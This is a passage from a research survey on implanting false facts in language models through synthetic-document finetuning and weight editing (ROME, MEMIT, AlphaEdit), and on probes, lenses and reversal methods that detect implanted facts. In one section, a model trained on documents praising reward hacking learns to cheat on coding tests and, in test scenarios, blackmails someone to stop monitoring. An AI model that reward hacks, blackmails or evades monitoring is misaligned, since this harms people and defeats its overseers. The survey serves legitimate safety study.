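For most facts, except the most egregious, the ordinary probe classified the false claim as true and the original, true answer as false. But it gave much the same readings for models that had only read the claim in a prompt, and those models often dropped the claim when challenged. A high reading therefore isn't enough to conclude that a model holds a claim firmly. When the researchers added the warning about false finetuning to the prompt, the readings fell more for prompted models than for finetuned ones.

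An ordinary probe is not trained on implanted facts, so it could miss a feature specific to them. Slocum and colleagues therefore built adversarial probes, trained to detect implanted falsehoods. They used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by the same method, and added 20 subjects on which the model had no extra training. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one.

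The implanted true facts are a control. They require the probe to find a direction in the activations that separates false statements from true ones, whether the true ones came from natural or synthetic documents. Without this control, a probe could succeed by detecting that a fact came from synthetic documents, even if the model didn't represent it as false.

These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before it. When the researchers trained the probes without the implanted true facts, the probes detected more of the false facts about events before the cutoff, but still mostly classified two of the five as true.

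The misses on after-cutoff events are less surprising, since those falsehoods contradicted nothing the model had learned. The before-cutoff facts did contradict earlier training, so they are better evidence that SDF can make a falsehood resemble ordinary knowledge, although there were only five of them. A miss shows only that a linear direction learned from the other 59 subjects failed on the subject being tested. The model might still represent the falsehood differently from true facts, in a way that is nonlinear or specific to that subject.

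### Why a detectable fact may still be believed

Slocum and colleagues also warn that a model does not necessarily disbelieve an implanted fact just because a probe can separate it from other knowledge. The activations may carry some trace of the training documents that has nothing to do with truth, much as a person may remember which facts came from a particular textbook without doubting any of them.

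The researchers broke down an adversarial probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into more interpretable features, to see what the probe was responding to. Among the resulting features, one was active on false geography, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada, and another on conspiracy theories. A third was active on hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon, so the model may represent some implanted facts a little like thought experiments.

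Other features responded to things being normal, traditional or cautious, and the probe treated them as evidence that a statement was true. The researchers suspect that these features reflect how the documents tend to present the implanted fact as unexpected. A probe that relied only on such features would be detecting the documents' style. This probe used both kinds of feature, so the model may retain some sign that the claims are false, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on it.

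The traces are difficult to remove. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports experiments on five false facts, including the cake advice and the Kansas vote. Training on fewer documents, or mixing in more unrelated text, weakened the bias in the model's activations towards the implanted subject. These changes also affected how far the model treated the fact as true, so it is hard to tell whether a weaker trace means the model learned the fact more naturally or learned it less well.

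### Looking for signs of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger tried a different way of reading activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into words that the model is inclined to produce, even if they never appear in its answer. At layer $l$, it computes

$$z_l = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $J_l$ is a matrix that approximates how a change in that activation would change the activation at the final layer. The model's final normalisation and its matrix $W_U$ then turn the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers measured how highly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" scored while the model processed an answer. If a model repeats something that it represents as false, these words should score highly in the middle layers.

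In the original model, the falsity words came up far more when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In a model trained by ordinary SDF, they came up for other false facts but not for the one it was trained on, which shows that finetuning hadn't simply removed the signal for falsehood. The prompt-conditioned model gave low readings for any false fact in its tag. These readings were similar to those of an SDF model on its own fact and no higher than those for true facts.

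Where a model would have rejected the false fact, the researchers had it process the prompt-conditioned model's text, so the comparison doesn't depend on the models writing different answers. Readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results.

When Sutradhar and Roger placed false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the trained models also gave lower readings than the original model, so some of the drop may come from a general weakening of the signal. They also fitted the lens on the original model, so it may read a finetuned one less accurately. A low reading shows only that the lens found no sign of doubt, not that the model represents the fact as true.

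### Training against the test

The lens matters partly because Sutradhar and Roger's reinforcement learning stage compromised their main behavioural measure. That stage rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without naming its source in its reasoning or its answer.

Before this training, a model that didn't mention the tag was more likely to be treating the fact as its own knowledge. Afterwards, not mentioning the tag is much weaker evidence of this, because a model that still follows the tag as an instruction gets the same reward for not mentioning it. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their belief rates harder to trust.

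Their tests under pressure suggest that the gain was at least partly superficial. The extra training raised the share of models' answers that survived the two rebuttals, but it slightly lowered belief in the false facts on questions that assumed the true ones. To hold on to the false fact, the model has to contradict the question. One such question was about the best ferry routes for seeing New York's skyline, when the tag placed the city in the Himalayas.

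The lens's readings are more trustworthy than the belief rate because the lens was not part of the reward. They would lose that advantage if researchers began training models to produce low readings.

### Effects on later training

If a model has really changed its view of something, the new view should affect what it learns next. Jose and Stastny tested this in an experiment on reward hacking. Following Slocum and colleagues' method, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) written to argue that reward hacking helps developers find and repair flaws.

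In the usual tests, the finetuned model expressed the implanted view far more often than the original model did. This held in direct questions and related tasks, after a warning about false finetuning, and during self-criticism and debate. The finetuned model also judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, where a model could earn rewards by cheating. They did four runs with the finetuned model and five with the original, and counted the runs in which the model learned to cheat. They then combined ten measures of bad behaviour into a single score. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and two from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for a legal violation.

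Learning to cheat did more harm to the finetuned models' other behaviour than to the original models', although the implanted view was intended to reduce that harm. The finetuned models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 and the original models between 0.25 and 0.36, where a higher score is worse. A permutation test gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

Part of this gap existed before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone had raised the rate of bad behaviour in the blackmail scenario from almost 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny therefore also computed the scores without that scenario:

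| Model | Before learning to cheat | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Finetuned on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large in the finetuned model. By contrast, when the prompt during reinforcement learning included a statement that cheating was acceptable, the original model scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The same idea therefore protected the model when it was in the prompt but not when it was in the documents.

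A second set of documents, 19,000 in all, did influence later learning. They claimed that models which reward hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on them clearly showed this tendency, but only after it had learned to reward hack. The original model learned to reward hack without developing the tendency.

After comparing the two sets, Jose and Stastny distinguished adding an association from overriding one. The first set had to override the link between cheating and being a bad model, and they suspect it strengthened that link instead. They used one base model and one training environment, and their documents, though numerous, contained a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data.

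The experiment shows that a model can pass the challenge tests without the implanted view having the expected effect on later training. It doesn't prove that the model was insincere when it approved of reward hacking, because reinforcement learning may act on associations that have little to do with what a model says it believes. The result may not apply to isolated facts such as an oven temperature, which are quite different from a moral view of cheating.

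### Is the true fact erased or suppressed?

Some true facts clearly survive training on false ones. The gravity model could still identify the inverse cube law as false, and Qwen's reasoning about cakes still contained 350°F. Both implanted facts are egregiously false, so the true versions had strong support in the pretraining data. Facts with less support may be easier to lose.

For the more plausible falsehoods, the evidence doesn't settle whether the model lost the original association or only came to favour another. The ordinary probe classified the true answer as false, but it would do so in either case. The web-search test doesn't settle the question either, because the search result supplied the truth. Tian and Rizoiu's models gave the right capitals again after corrective training but mostly couldn't use them in a guessing game, which suggests that a model can regain the direct answer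 without regaining everything it lost.

The question matters in practice because some researchers hope to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried this with hazardous biology. They had already found that removing such material from the pretraining data greatly reduced what models knew about it. They then used another language model to rewrite scientific texts in two versions, one with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with much more drastic changes, and added these texts to the final phase of pretraining.

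The false documents did not substantially suppress the knowledge, and the researchers found no convincing evidence that adding them worked better than only filtering out the true material. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the subject. Because those models had learned little of the true material, the higher scores aren't evidence that true knowledge had survived the false training.

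O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the scores rose because even false texts made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them guess. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers had removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some shortcuts may have remained.

They also suspect that rewriting texts one at a time didn't give the models a coherent set of false beliefs. Each text could contain a different error about the same fact, making the substitutions closer to random than consistent. A universe context is meant to prevent this, but writing one for a whole field of science would be far harder than for a cake.

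## Overwriting a single fact in the weights

Weight editing is the most controlled form of counterfactual substitution, because it replaces a single object for one subject and one relation. An edit might change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and it needs only one sentence of text. Finetuning on thousands of documents, by contrast, changes so much in a model that it is hard to tell what happened to the true fact. Many current editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it while trying to find out where a model stores facts, and described it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

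### How ROME changes a fact

The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the answer wrong. Then they repeated the noisy run while restoring one recorded activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token separately, and little came from attention, which moves information between tokens.

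Meng and colleagues therefore treat a middle feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. The layer turns its input into a key $k$, a list of numbers that identifies the subject. It then multiplies $k$ by a matrix $W$ to get a value $Wk$, another list of numbers, which carries information the model has stored about the subject. Later layers use this value to produce "Paris". ROME changes $W$ so that the tower's key retrieves a different value.

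The key varies a little with whatever text comes before the name. ROME puts 50 short random texts in front of "Eiffel Tower" and averages the resulting keys, which gives $k_*$. It then searches for a target value $v_*$ which, substituted for the layer's output at the end of the name, makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. No weights have changed yet. The edit itself is one calculation:

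$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the new matrix, and $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the target value and the layer's current value. The matrix $C$ equals $KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys of existing knowledge. The researchers estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

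The formula also shows what happens to every other subject. For a subject with key $k$, the retrieved value changes by

$$(\hat{W} - W)k = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for the tower and close to 0 for a subject whose key has little in common with the tower's. If it were 0.1 for the Louvre, the Louvre's value would move a tenth as far in the same direction. ROME uses the update that keeps such changes as small as possible over all existing keys together, but it can't make them all zero.

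### CounterFact

To test their method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false facts that the model initially finds less probable than the true ones. Its main measures each compare the probabilities of the true and false objects:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the false object is more probable in response to the original prompt.
- The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to reworded prompts.
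- The neighbourhood score uses similar subjects for which the original object is correct, such as the Louvre for Paris, and counts how often the true object is still more probable.

The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, with each edit made separately. Both kinds of finetuning train one layer on the false statement, and constrained finetuning also limits how much each weight can change.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
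|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained finetuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Finetuning also made the model give the false answer for neighbouring subjects, and with constrained finetuning the model often failed to reproduce the false fact when the wording changed. ROME avoided both problems. After it changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several wordings and still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy.

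These scores only require "Rome" to be more probable than "Paris", though, and a third city could be more probable than either. The edits also work in only one direction. If an edit changes the city in "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model may complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" as it did before.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over new and old associations together. Its update to a layer is

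$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, $R$ holds the differences between their target values and their current ones, and $C_0$ represents the existing keys, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also divides the change among several layers, six of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

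The researchers inserted 10,000 true facts into GPT-J in this way. The model then answered 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases correctly. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they applied ROME to the same facts one after another, accuracy was 21.0% on the inserted facts and 0.9% on the unrelated ones.

MEMIT still trades old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix $K_0$ and calculate a projection $P$ that restricts any change to directions these keys don't use. Then $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and so

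$$(W + \Delta P)\,K_0 = W K_0$$

which means that the layer retrieves the same values as before for all 100,000 facts. Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly, so the researchers count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys vary along it, is below 0.01. In practice, therefore, the equation holds only approximately.

After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit reached an efficacy of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. AlphaEdit is designed to leave other facts alone, and its neighbourhood score was also the highest of the three. But that score was 67.9%, down from 89.5% in the unedited model, because the edits had changed the preferred answer for many similar subjects.

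### Ripple effects

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, the people around it mostly speak Italian, and a visitor from Berlin should book a ticket to Rome. The tower's height shouldn't change, and its time zone shouldn't either, because France and Italy share one. The Louvre should stay in Paris. The edit leaves other answers open, such as whether the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, for which the tower was built, moved too.

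*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark for ripple effects, the consequences an edit should have for other facts. The results covered only successful edits and questions whose underlying facts the model had known beforehand. ROME, MEMIT and the older method MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the kind of fact. The edited models did well when a question used another name for the subject, but much worse when they had to combine the new fact with another one. GPT-J with a ROME edit drew the right logical consequences 5.5% of the time for well-known subjects, compared with 53.8% for randomly chosen ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a well-known subject.

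Cohen and colleagues got better results when they left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. For LLaMA 7B, this scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. The models could therefore work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt.

Edits also damaged other facts about the same subject. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 38% of questions about the subject's other attributes, although it had answered all of them correctly before. This would make sense if the layer stores everything about a subject in a single value, because the edit replaces that whole value and protects only what the model predicts after "[subject] is a".

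*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why an edited fact fails as a step in reasoning. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model asked what language people speak in the tower's city has to get from the tower to Rome and then from Rome to Italian. He, Chen and colleagues applied ROME at different depths and found that an edit in a late layer can supply "Rome" only after the layers that would have looked up facts about Rome. Late edits also generalised poorly. In other cases the model overfitted to the edit and gave the new object whatever the question asked, as if it answered "Rome" when asked for the language. Making redundant edits raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 points, a 96% increase, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. It also made the edits somewhat less specific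 and the model's language less natural.

Scores on such questions can be too high for a model that overfits. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports that in 1,852 cases of MQuAKE-CF-3K, a widely used set of multi-step questions, the edited object is the final answer. A model can get these right by repeating the new object without reasoning.

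### When the test supplies part of the answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, argue that the near-perfect scores in this field come partly from how researchers calculate them. One of their questions is whom Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Under teacher forcing, a common scoring method, the model is given "Horacio" before it predicts the rest of the name, even if it would have started with a different word. Many tests also cut the response off at the length of the correct answer, so anything the model would add after that point doesn't lower its score.

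Researchers edited models to correct their answers to questions the models had got wrong, then had another language model judge the full responses. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods had an average success rate of 38.5%, whereas earlier tests had suggested about 96%. The 38.5% average includes one method that succeeded 1.2% of the time. ROME succeeded on 58.5% of the questions with Llama 2 7B and 69.1% with Llama 3 8B.

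Cutting off the response affected scores more than teacher forcing did. For ROME on Llama 3 8B, with only the question in the prompt, making the model write its own answer lowered the score from 98.5% to 96.7%. Letting it continue until it stopped on its own lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. In some of these failures, then, the model didn't stop writing, which doesn't show that it missed the fact. Sutradhar and Roger found similar rambling after document finetuning.

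The false facts in CounterFact did better than the 38.5% suggests. With ROME, 84% to 88% of them passed the stricter test on the original question, depending on the model. Only 42% to 49% passed on reworded questions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, suspected that editing links a name to a word regardless of what the sentence says. They changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then prompted the model with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". It answered "English". With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer for 95.6% of ordinary CounterFact prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. Eight other methods gave similar results.

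They conclude that editing relies on shortcuts, but negation is weak evidence for this because unedited models can also ignore "not", as Marks and Tegmark found with negated sentences. The results also vary widely between datasets. On one of the four, AlphaEdit's figures were 65.4% for ordinary prompts and 4.2% for negated ones, which is roughly the desired result.

In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, Liu and colleagues gave the model the complete edited statement and asked whether it was true or false. Qwen2.5 7B, edited with AlphaEdit, produced the new object for 86.0% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 31.2% of the statements to be true, so it usually rejected sentences that it had completed with the new object.

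### What happens as edits accumulate

Each edit slightly changes the values of other subjects, and the changes add up. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the early evidence from GPT-J. As the number of ROME or MEMIT edits grew, the neighbourhood score declined steadily, and eventually the model collapsed. The model forgot roughly a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME.

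The decline is steeper on full responses. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections one at a time, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of them in any of three models. Both methods also scored under 3% on preserving answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but it scored below 30% at every batch size. The order of the edits explains part of these low scores. When the researchers split 100 edits into five batches, success on the first batch dropped sharply as they added the others.

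AlphaEdit delays the problem. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the method's published scores at 2,000 edits, then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | No edits | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
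| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

Efficacy compares the probabilities of the true and false answers, so a model that has lost both would score about 50%, the same as one that kept half of its edits. At 5,000 edits, the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores were also near 50%, which suggests that the models could no longer distinguish the two answers.

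General ability declined as well. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score for refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J was much more stable, although it started from lower scores on some tests.

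Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit runs out of unused directions, because the supply is finite and each new batch of edits must also avoid disturbing earlier ones. This would explain why all four models failed at about the same point, but not why GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits. The researchers leave open whether that recovery is real or an error in the evaluation.

Fang and colleagues attribute the damage from older methods to overfitting. They argue that edits shift the distribution of a model's activations, so later layers receive inputs unlike those they learned to process. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study based on synthetic data, offers a geometric explanation. A model arranges its representations of related entities in a common structure, and an edit that moves one of them distorts the structure around it. Under this hypothesis,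 an edit does more damage when the new fact is further from the old one, so moving the Eiffel Tower to a suburb of Paris should do less harm than moving it to Tokyo. The hypothesis would also explain why an edit can damage facts about entities it never mentions.

AlphaEdit works poorly on some models from the start. With Gemma 2 2B, efficacy was 45.3% after 2,000 edits, and with Phi-3 it hardly changed. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before passing it on, so an edit may not have the effect assumed in the formula. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their scores were excellent. They couldn't establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

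### Why edited clauses don't add up to a belief

Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit as their example of weight editing in tests of belief depth, which measure whether a model applies a fact elsewhere, defends it and represents it as true. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The edited models often picked up one aspect or consequence of a false fact but didn't connect it with the others.

A language model rewrote each clause of the universe context as a subject with an old and a new object, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". Much of what makes a false world coherent doesn't fit this form. A clause explaining why the cake doesn't burn has no single true object to replace, and neither does a clause introducing the invented Dr Elena Marconi.

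ROME and MEMIT also have difficulty editing several facts about one subject, because the key depends only on the subject's name, not on the relation. Two edits about cakes, one for the temperature and one for the butter, therefore have the same key but different target values, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The layer can retrieve only one value per key, and the average, $(v_1 + v_2)/2$, has the smallest total squared error. AlphaEdit adds its projection to MEMIT, so it probably has the same problem.

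Even if every edit succeeded, the procedure would not link them to one another. The search for a target value uses only prompts that name the subject. A question about a bakery's maintenance budget may never lead the model to produce the key for cake temperature, in which case it would not retrieve 450°F. Training on documents about bakery budgets teaches the model to connect the two. The experiments of Slocum and colleagues don't separate these explanations, and each may account for part of the failure.

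One can object that this comparison tests editing on a task it wasn't designed for. Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, and say it isn't meant as a practical method for training at scale. Teaching a model that Friedrich Merz has replaced Olaf Scholz as German chancellor calls for a small correction that changes nothing else, and training on 20 million tokens would be a wasteful way to make it.

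This is a fair defence against the belief-depth results, because a false world described over several paragraphs is not a small correction. It is less convincing against the rest of the evidence. A change of chancellor also has consequences, and Yang and colleagues tested small corrections. ROME fixed between 56% and 69% of these when it made each one in a fresh copy of the model.

### Finding and undoing an edit

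An edit adds a matrix to the original weights, so anyone who has the original weights can remove it by subtraction. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers the harder case of someone who has only the edited model and doesn't know which fact has changed.

To identify the new object, the researchers trained part of the model on 600 edited matrices, each paired with the object the edit had inserted. For new ROME edits, the trained model output the correct object 99% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5 7B. It did nearly as well on kinds of relation that were absent from its training. The researchers think this works because editing makes the new object far too prominent in the matrix.

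The same prominence makes it possible to undo an edit. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, which one can put in order of size:

$$W' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix, $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the directions of each piece, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. If the edit dominates the largest pieces, leaving out the first few should remove it. In GPT-2 XL, the first piece alone closely matched the edit, and leaving out 11 pieces restored the model's original next token for about 94% of edits. In Llama 3 8B, leaving out 15 pieces restored it for 80%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best result was 63%, and the false answer persisted in roughly a quarter of cases.

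This is strong evidence that a single weight edit usually suppresses the original fact without erasing it, since the procedure contains no information about what the answer used to be. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) provides further evidence from three types of prompt designed to bring back the old answer, which succeeded in 38 to 62% of cases after ROME edits with 100% efficacy. The edited models that labeled their new facts false may also have been drawing on the original ones.

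*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) makes the reversal more precise by shrinking only the parts of the large pieces that belong to chosen edits. In models with 100 edits, the method can reverse one edit or 50 at once, and in most settings the model's answers to questions about the reversed edits come close to a reference model's.

Detection is less reliable when the editing method is unknown. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing, points out that earlier detectors need labelled examples of edited facts and a list of facts to check, and that they perform poorly on some editing methods, especially when the facts differ from those in their training data. Finetuning on documents is harder still, because it changes many matrices throughout the model and leaves no single edited matrix from which to remove the largest pieces. The success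 of these reversals also doesn't show that the original fact survives finetuning.

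## How false training damages the recall of other facts

Each weight edit slightly disturbs a model's recall of other facts, and finetuning changes far more of the network than an edit does. A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F might therefore also get worse at questions unrelated to baking. This could happen because learning a new fact disturbs stored facts that resemble it, because a surprising word from the training text turns up in other answers, or because the model learns to answer as an unreliable person would.

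Only the imitation of an unreliable speaker requires the training text to be false. True facts that the model didn't already know could cause the other kinds of damage. To show that falsity itself does harm, an experiment has to compare false facts with true ones that are equally new to the model and written in the same form, and few experiments do this.

### True facts that the model did not know

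The best-known experiment used only true facts. Gekhman and colleagues first graded facts by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, could already recall them. About 36% were Unknown, meaning the model never gave the right answer. The top grade of Known facts, HighlyKnown, was for those where the model's most probable answer was right in every prompt.

They then finetuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the facts it already knew. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Until then the Unknown examples did no harm, and removing them barely changed the accuracy. Over 50 passes the model learned the Unknown examples too, and its accuracy on the test questions fell.

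The relation was close to linear:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two counts are how many examples of each type the model has learned so far. If half of the examples are Unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. In one such run, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end.

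The average includes many questions the model could never answer, so it understates the damage to facts the model knew well. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training when every training example was Unknown, but stayed above 98% when every example was HighlyKnown.

Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven types of question that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support. Replacing the Unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline, which fits this explanation. The model then answered only a little over half of the test questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8% however long the training lasted.

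Since all the training facts were true, falsity can't explain the damage. The comparison with known facts shows that novelty was enough.

### Why learning about Bergadena harms Milan

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When they trained only on the known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

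Researchers considered three explanations for why training on false facts damages the recall of other facts. If the model learns to guess, training on any unknown facts should do similar damage. If it runs out of room to store facts, the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how similar the new and old facts are.

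To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had meaningless labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned all of the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real places fell 39 points from its peak after a million facts about places with name-like names, but no more than 4 points after a million facts about places with labels. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may put Milan there too, but learning the same about a label has almost no such effect.

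The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with meaningless ones. Before any finetuning, they measured how similar the model's activations for these names were to those for real cities.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
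| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Training the model on a million places with plausible names lowered its recall of other facts by 38 to 41 points, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or labels.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with the same picture of keys and values that underlies ROME. Suppose a training step teaches the model that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a$. For a stored subject $h$, the score of any answer $y$ then changes by

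$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the direction in the network that represents answer $y$, and $\bar{u}$ is the average of such directions weighted by the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. It is large for Bergadena and Milan, so some of the push towards Greece reaches Milan. The total disturbance depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, so doubling the overlap does as much damage as quadrupling the number of facts. Facts that the model holds with a wide margin over the next-best answer are more likely to survive.

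The formula predicts which names do more damage but not how much they do, and Kaplan and colleagues claim only that it predicts the order. With the similarities in the table as overlaps, the formula predicts that a million labels should do far more harm than 10,000 name-like places, but the labels did less.

The guessing explanation may also still be partly right. A model can easily tell a label from a place name, so it might learn to guess only when it sees a label. The gradual rise in damage with the altered names makes this less likely, but an altered name is also easier to recognise as odd.

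Bergadena doesn't exist, so invented facts about it contradict nothing the model has learned. Kaplan and colleagues didn't train a model to place a real city in the wrong country, but their formula suggests that this would do more damage. The model already gives Italy a high score for Bergamo, so training it to answer Greece would lower Italy's score as well as raise Greece's, and both changes would partly carry over to Milan. Clemente and colleagues' experiments fit this prediction, because false facts that contradicted the model's knowledge did far more harm than false facts about invented people. That comparison is some of the best evidence that contradiction adds to the damage done by new facts.

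Broad benchmarks may not show the difference between training on false facts and training on true ones. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals, its score on academic questions fell by about as much as it did after training on the true capitals.

### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, which taught it the question format, and saved a copy. As they continued training on the full set, they penalised the model for departing from the copy's predictions:

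$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\bigr)$$

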